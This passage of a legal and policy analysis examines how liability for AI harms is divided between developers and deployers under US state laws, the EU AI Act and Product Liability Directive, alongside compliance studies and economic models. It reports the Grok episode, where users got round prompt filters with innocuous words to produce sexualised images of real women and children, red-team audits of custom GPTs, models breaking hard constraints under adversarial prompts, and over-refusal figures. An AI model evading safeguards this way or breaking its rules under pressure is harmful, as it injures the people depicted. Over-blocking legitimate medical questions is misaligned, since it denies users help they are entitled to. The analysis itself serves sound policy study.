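Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act divided duties between developers and deployers most explicitly. It covered AI that plays a large part in important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans and health care, and it addressed only unlawful discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation of the system's foreseeable uses, known harmful uses, training data, limitations and test methods. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, and tell people when using it to make such a decision.

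In return, the law would presume that a developer that met these duties had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence. This protects developers less than immunity would, because a developer with excellent documents and an obviously discriminatory model could still lose. But individuals could not sue under the act, and it would not cover a wrong answer about ibuprofen, which isn't discrimination. Colorado postponed the start date in 2025 and was still rewriting the law in 2026.

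Texas gives developers some protection that does not depend on documentation. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits building or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally inciting self-harm. The act does not make a company liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and an injured customer's ordinary tort claim is separate from it.

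The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the laws California, New York and Illinois have enacted for the most advanced models center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mostly set out developers' duties to the state and the public, and do little to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. California's law does require developers to publish a model's intended uses and the general restrictions on its use, so part of the usage policy is now compulsory there, but publishing it does not give developers immunity.

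Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected developers more broadly. Under the bill, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the threshold for critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI backed the bill. Like the RISE Act, it would shield developers from negligence claims if they published certain documents, but it would not require a professional between the model and the victims. People killed in a biological attack would not have chosen to use the model and could not have acted on anything in the report.

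Other state proposals favour the injured person. The *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), introduced by Senator Rachel Ventura, resembles the AI LEAD Act. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill for states. Under it, the frontier developer counts as the manufacturer unless a third party alters its model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would also void business contracts that move a frontier developer's liability to others, resolving the question about indemnities that the AI LEAD Act leaves open.

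### Instructions for use in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties in far more detail, though it uses different names. A "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A pharmacy chain that builds its own chatbot on a rented model would usually be both the chatbot's provider and its deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

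The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness, or form part of certain regulated products. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which it may endanger health or rights, and the human oversight it needs. A provider that wrote only "answers may be inaccurate" would not comply.

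Article 9 also puts instructions last. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. An American court following comment l, the Restatement passage that puts safer design ahead of warnings, would use much the same order.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed is dangerous, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A hospital could not meet these duties simply by telling an overworked doctor to check everything, because the doctor must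 also have the authority and support to intervene.

Article 53 covers the earlier step, in which the developer of a general-purpose model informs a business that builds a system on it. The developer must give the business enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet its own duties. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the technical means of integration, and information about the training data. They don't expressly include an error rate for drug interactions. Developers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

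Good documentation is therefore mostly an obligation under the AI Act. It helps the developer avoid fines but gives no immunity from an injured person's claim.

### Whether a usage policy can keep a system out of the high-risk class

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Forbidding high-risk uses in the usage policy therefore looks like an easy way for the developer of a general-purpose assistant to avoid the high-risk duties.

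The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leaves providers little room to avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded uses. The provider has to describe any limit clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

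DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thinks this may set a high bar, since many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers that broad disclaimers won't work and that they should take care with their marketing. If a company bans the use of its assistant to rank job applicants but shows a recruiter doing so in a promotional video, the ban would have almost no effect. The ban would probably count if the company kept recruitment out of its advertising, examples and sales presentations.

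The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission took comments on the draft until June 23, 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

#### When the deployer becomes the provider

A consistent exclusion can be valuable because of Article 25. If an employer buys a general-purpose assistant whose provider has properly excluded recruitment, and uses it to rank applicants anyway, the employer changes the intended purpose to a high-risk one and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and meet a provider's other duties, although it may know almost nothing about how the model works. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this can happen to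 an organisation that did no development and only used an off-the-shelf tool.

A deployer can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one. In each case, the original provider is no longer responsible under the act for that particular system. It must normally cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

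This is the clearest transfer of responsibility in any of these laws, and a written prohibition helps bring it about. The transfer is fair enough when a large employer deliberately ignores the rules. It makes less sense for safety, because the company that best understands the model no longer has to help the company now responsible for it.

The pharmacy chatbot might be high-risk if EU law classed it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. That would be more likely if it gave customers individual advice about their medicines than if it repeated general information. Because the chain built the chatbot itself, it would be the provider from the start rather than becoming one under Article 25.

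None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Commission's draft gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### The new Product Liability Directive

People harmed by an AI system can seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a directive from 1985, but not under the AI Act. EU countries had to write the new directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A model released earlier may remain under the old rules, though a later update could be substantial enough to count as a new product.

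The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the maker's own servers. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive imposes strict liability for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers everything relevant, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration or by the way children behave. A toy maker's note that its bear is not for conversations about knives would therefore do little to protect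 the maker from liability.

Under the directive's preamble, warnings and other information supplied with a product cannot by themselves make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The wording recalls drug leaflets, but the rule applies to all products. A developer could still use its instructions to show what level of safety people were entitled to expect. For example, labelling a hospital tool as a second check for pharmacists creates different expectations from those a public chatbot seems to create.

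The timing rule also suits rented models. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, for example by supplying updates, the court can judge the product's safety at the later point when that control ends. If a defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. A developer that discovers the problem with blood thinners in March and fixes it in November would find the delay hard to justify.

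#### Developers as component makers

The maker of a defective component is liable if another manufacturer builds the component into a product and it makes that product defective. The pharmacy chain would probably count as the chatbot's manufacturer, and the developer as the maker of its main component. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the chain's design or from instructions the chain gave the developer. It could argue, for example, that the chain had told a sound model to answer quickly without asking questions.

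If both companies are liable, the customer can recover the whole loss from either. The chain's own mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the customer. If the customer's loss is €1 million and the chain is bankrupt, the developer pays the full €1 million, whereas in some American states it would pay only its own share.

Customers also get help proving their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its internal tests for drug interactions. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a customer could use a breach of the AI Act as evidence in a private lawsuit.

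The EU withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases outside product liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person under the directive. But an indemnity between the companies can still pass the €1 million on to a solvent pharmacy chain. The directive also allows small software makers to agree in advance that the manufacturer using their component will not seek reimbursement from them. So the customer is better protected than in most American states, while a large developer with strong contract terms may bear no more of the cost than it does there.

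## Which restrictions a model can enforce, and how well models do it

American courts and the EU's AI Act both prefer a safer design to a warning where the design is feasible. Whether a developer can turn a clause of its usage policy into model behaviour depends largely on the information the model receives. This consists of the deployer's standing instructions, the user's messages, and any records the deployer's software attaches. A model can follow some clauses from that text alone. Other clauses depend on facts that only the deployer has, such as the user's age or whether a pharmacist reads the answers. Some clauses impose duties that only an organisation can carry out.

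### Clauses a model can follow from the conversation

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule from OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT: "We don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship." If someone's standing instructions tell the model to act as a girlfriend, those instructions give it all the information it needs to apply this rule.

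A developer can train the model on conversations in which people ask it to be their partner, rewarding answers that decline. It can also add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, which helps if the training weakens in a long conversation, as happened with the AI teddy bear Kumma. Developers already do some of this. Klyman quotes OpenAI's account of removing some erotic material from GPT-4's training data and training the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

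Some clauses look simple but depend on a fact the model doesn't have. OpenAI, for example, told people who built custom GPTs not to compromise the privacy of others. Rodriguez and colleagues asked one cybersecurity GPT for monitoring tools. It helped when the request mentioned network administration and refused when the request said the target had not consented. When the request didn't mention consent, it helped again. Each answer was reasonable given the wording, but a user without the target's consent could get help by leaving that out.

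### Clauses that depend on what the deployer knows

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual medical advice before the customer receives it. The model can't verify whether a pharmacist will read its answer. A pharmacy chain could state in the system prompt that a pharmacist reviews each answer, but a chain that skips the review could write the same sentence. Training the model to refuse when the statement is missing would mostly lead deployers to add it, whether or not it is true.

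Customer vetting suits this clause better. The developer could ask the chain who will review the advice, request evidence such as a licence number, and then unlock individual medical advice for that account. On other accounts, the model would give general information and refer the user to a pharmacist. The restriction would still be built in, but would rely on a fact the developer had checked.

The developer could then monitor use to check whether the chain kept its promise. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used automated classifiers and human reviewers to find content that broke its policies, and warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. That approach would miss an unattended pharmacy chatbot, because the answers might contain nothing objectionable. The developer would have to look for other signs, such as customers regularly replying ten seconds after a long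 answer, which would show that nobody is reviewing the answers first.

### Duties only an organisation can carry out

Anthropic makes deployers responsible for deciding whether the model's outputs suit their use. For the pharmacy chain, this should mean writing test questions, having pharmacists grade the answers, and repeating the test when the model changes. A model can help write the questions, but it can't postpone the launch if the results are bad.

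The contract is the right tool, though Anthropic's current clause doesn't require proof. A stronger clause would require the chain to send its test results to the developer before launch, and let the developer withhold access until it receives them.

A model can also enforce only some rules about handling data. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions, the add-ons that connect a GPT to outside services. Several Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited, and only 5.8 per cent clearly disclosed what they collected. OpenAI could train a model not to pass on anything that looks like a password, but training a model cannot make an outside company publish an honest privacy policy.

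### How many written rules a model could keep

Rhodes and Singer (2026), two researchers at the company Confidential Core AI, tried in *BMMS* to count the rules that a model can keep or break by itself. They drew 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, financial regulations and AI transparency laws. Three language models from different companies then voted on whether an AI assistant could comply with or violate each obligation in a single answer or tool call. The majority vote was yes for 489 of them.

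The share was 68.0 per cent for the two developers' specifications and only 25.4 per cent for conduct regulation, which in this study meant rules for investment firms. The shares differ because developers' specifications mostly describe how the assistant itself should behave, while regulators write duties for companies, even when the subject is what a customer hears. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, one of the transparency laws in the study, requires the provider to design its system so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A model can easily say that it is an AI, but it can't fulfil a design duty.

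An expert checked 60 of the decisions without knowing how the models had voted. The expert agreed with 17 of the 18 acceptances from the developers' specifications and 4 of the 6 from conduct regulation. The expert would also have accepted 10 of the 18 rejected items from the specifications, but neither of the 2 from conduct regulation. The samples are small, but they suggest that the true gap between the two sources is, if anything, wider.

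A developer therefore cannot train a model directly on a usage policy written as a list of duties for customers. Someone first has to rewrite each clause as an instruction to the model, and some clauses cannot be rewritten that way.

### How well models kept them

Rhodes and Singer wrote four test prompts for each of 397 rules: a plain request, a scenario, a borderline case, and one that pressed the model to break the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers. The table gives each model's results on the hard constraints in its own developer's document, which are the rules worded as strict requirements.

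| Model | Document | Prompts that led to a violation | Rules broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude's constitution | 0 of 88 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's constitution | 3 of 87 (3.4%) | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's Model Spec | 58 of 160 (36.2%) | 70.7% |

The two figures for GPT-4o differ because a model fails a rule if it breaks it on even one of the four prompts. The 70.7 per cent works out at 29 of 41 hard constraints, so GPT-4o broke each of those 29 on two of the four prompts on average. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users would see a violation, because a quarter of the prompts were deliberately adversarial.

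GPT-4o complied much less under pressure. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, its overall score was 0.213 lower on the adversarial prompts than on the plain requests, while the two Claude models scored about the same on both. Deployers whose users argue with the chatbot would want to know about this difference.

The table exaggerates the difference between the companies, because the Model Spec seems to be harder to follow. The Claude models violated its hard constraints about 19 per cent of the time, roughly half GPT-4o's rate. The version of GPT-4o in the study was also sixteen months older than the Model Spec it was tested on, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text.

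To check whether model age explained the result, Rhodes and Singer tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released four months after that version of the Model Spec, using only the plain and adversarial prompts. GPT-5.5 violated hard constraints, its own developer's strictest rules, on 31.7 per cent of these prompts. That was better than GPT-4o's 41.5 per cent but worse than the Claude models' 22 to 23 per cent. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and may do better.

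Favouritism doesn't explain why the Claude judge in Rhodes and Singer's study gave other Claude models the best marks. Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI regrade a sample of the answers, and the Claude models' violation rates stayed below 8 per cent under all three judges. GPT-4o's rate was 35.0 per cent under the Claude judge, 22.5 per cent under Google's and 42.5 per cent under OpenAI's, so anyone quoting an exact percentage should say which model did the grading. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tested chatbots against organisations' own policies, also found that error estimates varied with the judge, and that even strong human annotators had difficulty judging the answers.

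The study also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that providers' usage policies prohibit. Rhodes and Singer argue that models obey such rules most reliably, so leaving them out makes the models look worse than they are. That is plausible, but the researchers could not check it, and some of these rules presumably cover the most harmful content. The models also look worse because the researchers' shortened versions of some rules dropped exceptions, so a model that correctly applied an exception could be marked as violating the rule.

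These results concern model specifications, which differ from usage policies. Klyman explains that a usage policy governs what users do, whereas a model behaviour policy governs what the model does. The pharmacy chain could break the usage policy by running the chatbot unattended, even if the model followed its specification perfectly. The study included one acceptable-use policy, from the financial industry group FS-ISAC, and GPT-4o scored 0.473 on it, compared with 0.708 on the developers' specifications. But the study tested only 11 of that policy's rules, too few to support a general conclusion.

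### Audits of custom GPTs

Rodriguez and colleagues tested finished products, in this case custom GPTs, against OpenAI's usage policy. Anyone can build a custom GPT by writing instructions, uploading files and connecting outside services, without retraining the model. OpenAI reviews each one before it appears in the GPT Store. The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", sent five direct requests to each of 782 GPTs, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

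The researchers found that 58.7 per cent of the GPTs gave at least one answer that broke the policy. The rate was 98.0 per cent for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones. These figures don't represent the whole store, because the researchers looked for GPTs that were likely to break the policy. They also had to expand OpenAI's short rules into detailed criteria. For example, they counted a request for a complete essay as academic dishonesty, though OpenAI might have judged some of those requests more leniently.

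The researchers then sent 688 of the same sets of prompts to ordinary ChatGPT. With both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the verdict was the same as for the custom GPT in about 93 per cent of cases. Where GPT-4 and the custom GPT differed, only the custom GPT broke the policy in 34 cases, and only GPT-4 did in 14. Most violations therefore came from the base model, though some builders added to them. Several romantic GPTs adopted explicit personas or advertised similar chatbots elsewhere, which the base models did not do.

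This matters for the argument that a deployer can take responsibility for a model's behaviour. A homework helper built on a model that writes essays on request inherits that behaviour. The study didn't test what happened when builders wrote instructions against it, so it doesn't show that they were unable to prevent it. Such instructions would probably have helped, though not reliably. *Offscript* (2025) tested 65 sets of users' custom instructions, and an automated auditor flagged possible violations of 84.6 per cent of them, but at least one of two human experts saw a real violation in only 48.1 per cent of the flagged conversations.

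Tests that use single requests can also miss failures. In *PROBE* (2026), an auditing model posed as a customer of a flight-booking agent, and many failures appeared only after several ordinary exchanges about dates and destinations. Rodriguez and colleagues left out indirect requests, such as those presented as fiction, partly because three researchers agreed little better than chance on whether the answers broke the rules. Developers will struggle to train a model to avoid violations that the people who wrote the criteria can't agree on.

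Writing the audit's prompts and judging the answers cost $10.06 in total, or just over a cent per GPT. When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI expressed interest but asked them to submit a separate form for each GPT. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store.

### The Grok image episode

In late 2025 and early 2026, the chatbot Grok departed from a written rule on a huge scale. The most detailed account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI developed Grok, and its sister company, X Corp., offered it on the social network X. Both companies maintained that sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent had no place on their platforms.

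On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI introduced a button that let people edit images on X, including other users' photographs. Within days, users were turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. The Commissioner did not endorse a number but concluded that such images were present.

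The companies said that "adversarial users" had broken their policies and got round the safeguards by using harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". This explains why a prompt filter might fail, but a filter that examined the finished picture would not have depended on the words. Users who try to get round a safeguard are also one of the main reasons for having it.

X first responded publicly by relying on the written rule. In early January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Mullick's *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (2026) reports that the company changed the product after that, first limiting image editing to paying users in January, and later restricting the editing of pictures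 of real people and promising proactive monitoring.

Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from around the new year, but in close to 10 per cent of those from mid-January. The restrictions may explain some of that drop, though publicity could also have changed how people used the tool. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

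X Corp. and xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that the companies therefore had no duty to obtain the consent of the people in the pictures. The Office rejected this in June 2026 because the companies had developed, hosted and offered the tool as part of their business, and it found that both had broken Canadian privacy law. It accepted that they had since added several layers of safeguards, but it left the case unresolved because it said they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

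The ruling concerns consent to the use of personal information, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would decide a tort claim. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes it to mean that developers may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse. The practical consequences were limited, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, used the case to call for the power to fine companies and issue binding orders, according to a news release from his office.

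European regulators have moved more slowly. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case on January 12. Three days later it called X's changes a "welcome development" but continued investigating, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a note by the law firm CMS. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by October 14 it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had made no finding. On January 26, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks before deploying it in the EU.

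An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect in early December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed new rules or should have enforced its existing ones.

The protection of the people in these photographs depended on what the software would do with a picture of them. A warning to users could not have protected them. They had not agreed to the usage policy, and many may never have used Grok.

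### The cost of refusing too much

Sexual images of children are illegal regardless of consent, so a model needs no further information to refuse a request for one. Consent matters for pictures of adults, and Grok could not determine whether the person in a photograph had given it. The developer can avoid this problem with a stricter rule that the model never removes clothing from a picture of a real person. The rule would inconvenience a swimwear retailer if the people it photographs had agreed to such edits, but that inconvenience seems small compared with the harm the rule would prevent.

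The balance is less favourable for medical questions, and recent evidence on how often models refuse legitimate ones is thin. Rhodes and Singer report that on the Model Spec prompts, the two Claude models declined to engage 3.7 and 4.6 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 3.3 per cent. These rates are too low to explain the Claude models' better scores. But they do not measure over-refusal, because the researchers wrote the prompts to test rules, and such prompts are quite unlike an ordinary customer's question about ibuprofen.

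Strict rules can also hinder safety research, as Klyman warned in 2024. Rhodes and Singer left 88 rules untested because of providers' usage policies. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge breaking OpenAI's terms of service by automating conversations with custom GPTs, because OpenAI offered no approved way to test the GPTs at scale.

Even an accurate filter can block many harmless questions if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people ask 5 million questions about painkillers a year, and 50,000 of those questions come from people who take a blood thinner. A filter that relies only on the conversation blocks 90 per cent of the dangerous questions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 45,000 dangerous questions and 247,500 harmless ones, so about 85 per cent of the questions it blocks are harmless. The developer can build the filter, but only the pharmacy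 chain can supply prescription records. If the chain connects those records and the share of harmless questions blocked falls to 0.1 per cent, the filter blocks fewer than 5,000 of them.

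## Whether shifting responsibility weakens the developer's incentive to build safer models

A developer can build a restriction into its model, or it can write a rule and leave deployers to follow it. If deployers bear the cost of the resulting injuries, the developer may have less reason to build the restriction. This argument has three premises:

1. The developer can reduce the harm more cheaply than its deployers can.
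2. Shifting responsibility removes most of the harm's expected cost from the developer.
3. No other pressure on the developer replaces that cost.

The developer can usually prevent harm at lower cost than the deployer when the fault is in the model, but not when the safeguard depends on something only the deployer has, such as prescription records. How much of the cost of injuries the developer avoids depends on the legal device. A warning to the deployer would normally defeat only a failure-to-warn claim and leave a design-defect claim in place, whereas a solvent deployer's indemnity, or an immunity like the one in the RISE Act, could remove nearly all of the cost. The premise that other pressures would not make up for the lost liability is the most open to dispute, because a deployer that bears the cost of injuries has a reason to pay for a safer model.

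### Why the shift might change very little

Suppose a pharmacy chain expects to pay $1 million a year in damages if it uses the present model, but only $200,000 if the developer trains the model to ask customers about their other medicines. The chain should be willing to pay up to $800,000 a year more for the safer model. If that exceeds the cost of the training, the developer can profit from it, even if no court could order the developer to pay damages.

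*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) sets out the economics of this argument for products such as guns and lawnmowers, whose users sometimes hurt other people. In its model, manufacturers compete and buyers can see how safe each product is. If users can afford to pay for all the harm they cause, making them alone liable gives the best possible result. They take proper care, demand safe designs, and don't buy the product when its benefits are smaller than its full cost, including injuries. In the AI case, the deployer is the user and the pharmacy's customer is the person who gets hurt.

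This serious objection to the incentive argument suggests that an indemnity between a developer and a large hospital group may change who pays without making the model worse. But it assumes that deployers can pay, can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and can get a developer to respond.

### Deployers that cannot pay

A start-up with $50,000 in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million injury creates an expected harm of $10,000 a year. The founders can lose only what the company has, so their expected loss is $500 a year, and they would pay no more than that for a model that removed the danger. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Hay and Spier credit a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell with formalising it.

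In Hay and Spier's model, users who can't pay full damages take too few precautions, buy too much of the product, and want cheap, fairly dangerous products, which the market supplies. Their remedy is to make the user pay first and the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. In the start-up's case, the founders would pay $50,000 and the developer $950,000. Together they would bear the whole cost of the injury, so the developer would have a reason to make the model safer and to charge a price that reflects the risk.

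It also matters whether the injured person is a buyer. Someone who buys a dangerous tool for personal use has a reason to pay for safety even if nobody is liable. The women whose photographs Grok altered were not buying anything, so the market gave them no way to pay for a safeguard. If the business or user responsible can't pay damages, or is hard to find, the price of the model will not reflect the harm to people like them.

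Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall has a drawback when some buyers are more dangerous than others, because the higher price can drive away the harmless ones. Hay and Spier give an example in which each unit of a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other buyer causes $300 of harm and values the product at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable, competition brings the price down to $10 and everybody buys. If it is liable, it has to add the average harm of $3, and at $13 the 99 harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310 and only the dangerous buyer remains. The total benefit, after subtracting production costs and harm, falls from about $296 to one cent.

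An AI developer that charged every small business the same price could cause a milder version of this, with recipe apps helping to pay for injuries caused by medical apps. But in the example, the manufacturer can't tell its buyers apart. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can ask what a customer is building, monitor how the customer uses the model, and require insurance from customers that give medical advice. It can't do these things once it has published the weights.

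### Deployers that cannot see what they are buying

A chain will pay $800,000 for a safer model only if it believes the model is safer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies what happens when a buyer can't tell whether a model is safer. In the paper's model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may hurt a client, and can buy an AI system's recommendation first. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, and the expert can pay to double-check a recommendation.

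If the expert can observe the system's accuracy, making the expert liable leads the developer to invest the right amount, much as in Hay and Spier's model. If the developer's investment is hidden from the expert, the developer can't charge more for it, so it invests nothing unless it is liable itself. However, making the developer liable gives the expert less reason to check for mistakes, since the developer will pay for them.

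De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better than making the developer liable only if it gets the expert to check. They illustrate this with a risky option that is worth 4 to the expert and has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm of 20, plus a loss of 4 to the expert's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80 per cent of hallucinations. Solving their equations with these numbers shows that expert liability does better when the technology's initial reliability is between roughly 14 and 65 per cent. Above that range, developer liability does better, although the expert then stops checking altogether. The exact percentages mean little outside the example, but the direction is plausible, because human checking adds less as models improve, and further improvement by the developer matters relatively more.

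The model suits a hospital better than a retail chatbot. A doctor can check each answer before acting on it, so making the doctor or the hospital liable can have some benefit. Nobody checks the pharmacy chatbot's answers before customers read them, so the main benefit of expert liability in the model is missing.

Good system cards would support the developer's argument that shifting responsibility doesn't weaken its incentive to build safer models. If a card reported how often the model misses drug interactions, and an independent laboratory had confirmed the figure, deployers could compare models and pay for the better one. Most deployers now get only general warnings, so a developer that spends $2 million fixing the problem has trouble proving to customers that it did.

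### Deployers that cannot bargain

A small deployer usually accepts the developer's standard terms or goes without the model. Having few suppliers makes this worse, because a business that dislikes one developer's terms may find similar ones elsewhere. Still, a shortage of competitors doesn't defeat the bargaining objection. De Chiara and colleagues assume a single developer, which still invests properly under expert liability if accuracy is visible, because it can charge for the improvement.

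The incentive is harder to preserve when many deployers share one model. Suppose safety training costs $2 million and would save each of 200 deployers $50,000. Together they would gain $10 million, but no single deployer would pay for the training alone, and each would rather let the others pay. The developer can solve this by raising its price for everyone or selling the safer version separately, but it needs to know that enough customers care about the added safety. Customers who don't expect to be sued, or couldn't pay if they were, may prefer the cheaper version.

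So the objection is strongest for a few large, well-informed deployers and weakest for the start-ups and toy makers that a developer knows least about. Their indemnities are also worth the least, so the developer keeps some liability unless a court or statute has removed it.

### When a rule for deployers lets the developer do less

Developers may also cut back on safety because they expect deployers to make up the difference. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety rule for deployers can cause this. In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the technology to a safety level β₀. The deployer then raises it to a final level β₁, and the two companies share the revenue, which increases with the final level. Their payoffs are:

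- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs depend on squares, each additional unit of safety costs more than the one before.

Suppose r = 2, δ = 0.5, and c₀ = c₁ = 0.5. The developer's payoff is then β₁ − 0.5β₀², and the deployer's is β₁ − 0.5(β₁ − β₀)². The deployer moves last, so we solve for its choice first. Each extra unit of safety earns it 1, and the marginal cost equals the amount it has already added, so it adds 1 whatever the developer supplied.

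The developer can predict this. If it supplies β₀, the final level will be β₀ + 1 and its payoff will be β₀ + 1 − 0.5β₀², which is highest when β₀ is 1. Without any rule, the developer supplies 1, the deployer adds 1, and the final level is 2. Each company's payoff is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now a regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach at least 1.8, which is below the 2 the companies were already reaching. If the developer supplies nothing, the deployer has to add the full 1.8 itself. That costs the deployer 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 and earns it 1.8, so it is left with 0.18 and still prefers to stay in the market. The developer earns 1.8 and spends nothing, which is better than its earlier 1.5.

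The developer has no better choice than to supply 0, so the final level drops from 2 to 1.8. Supplying any amount up to 0.8 would waste money, because the deployer would add less and the final level would still be 1.8. If the developer supplied more than 0.8, the most it could earn would again be 1.5.

A separate rule for each company works better. If the developer has to reach 1.2 and the deployer has to reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 at a cost of 0.72 and earns 2.4.

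| Rule | Developer supplies | Final level | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
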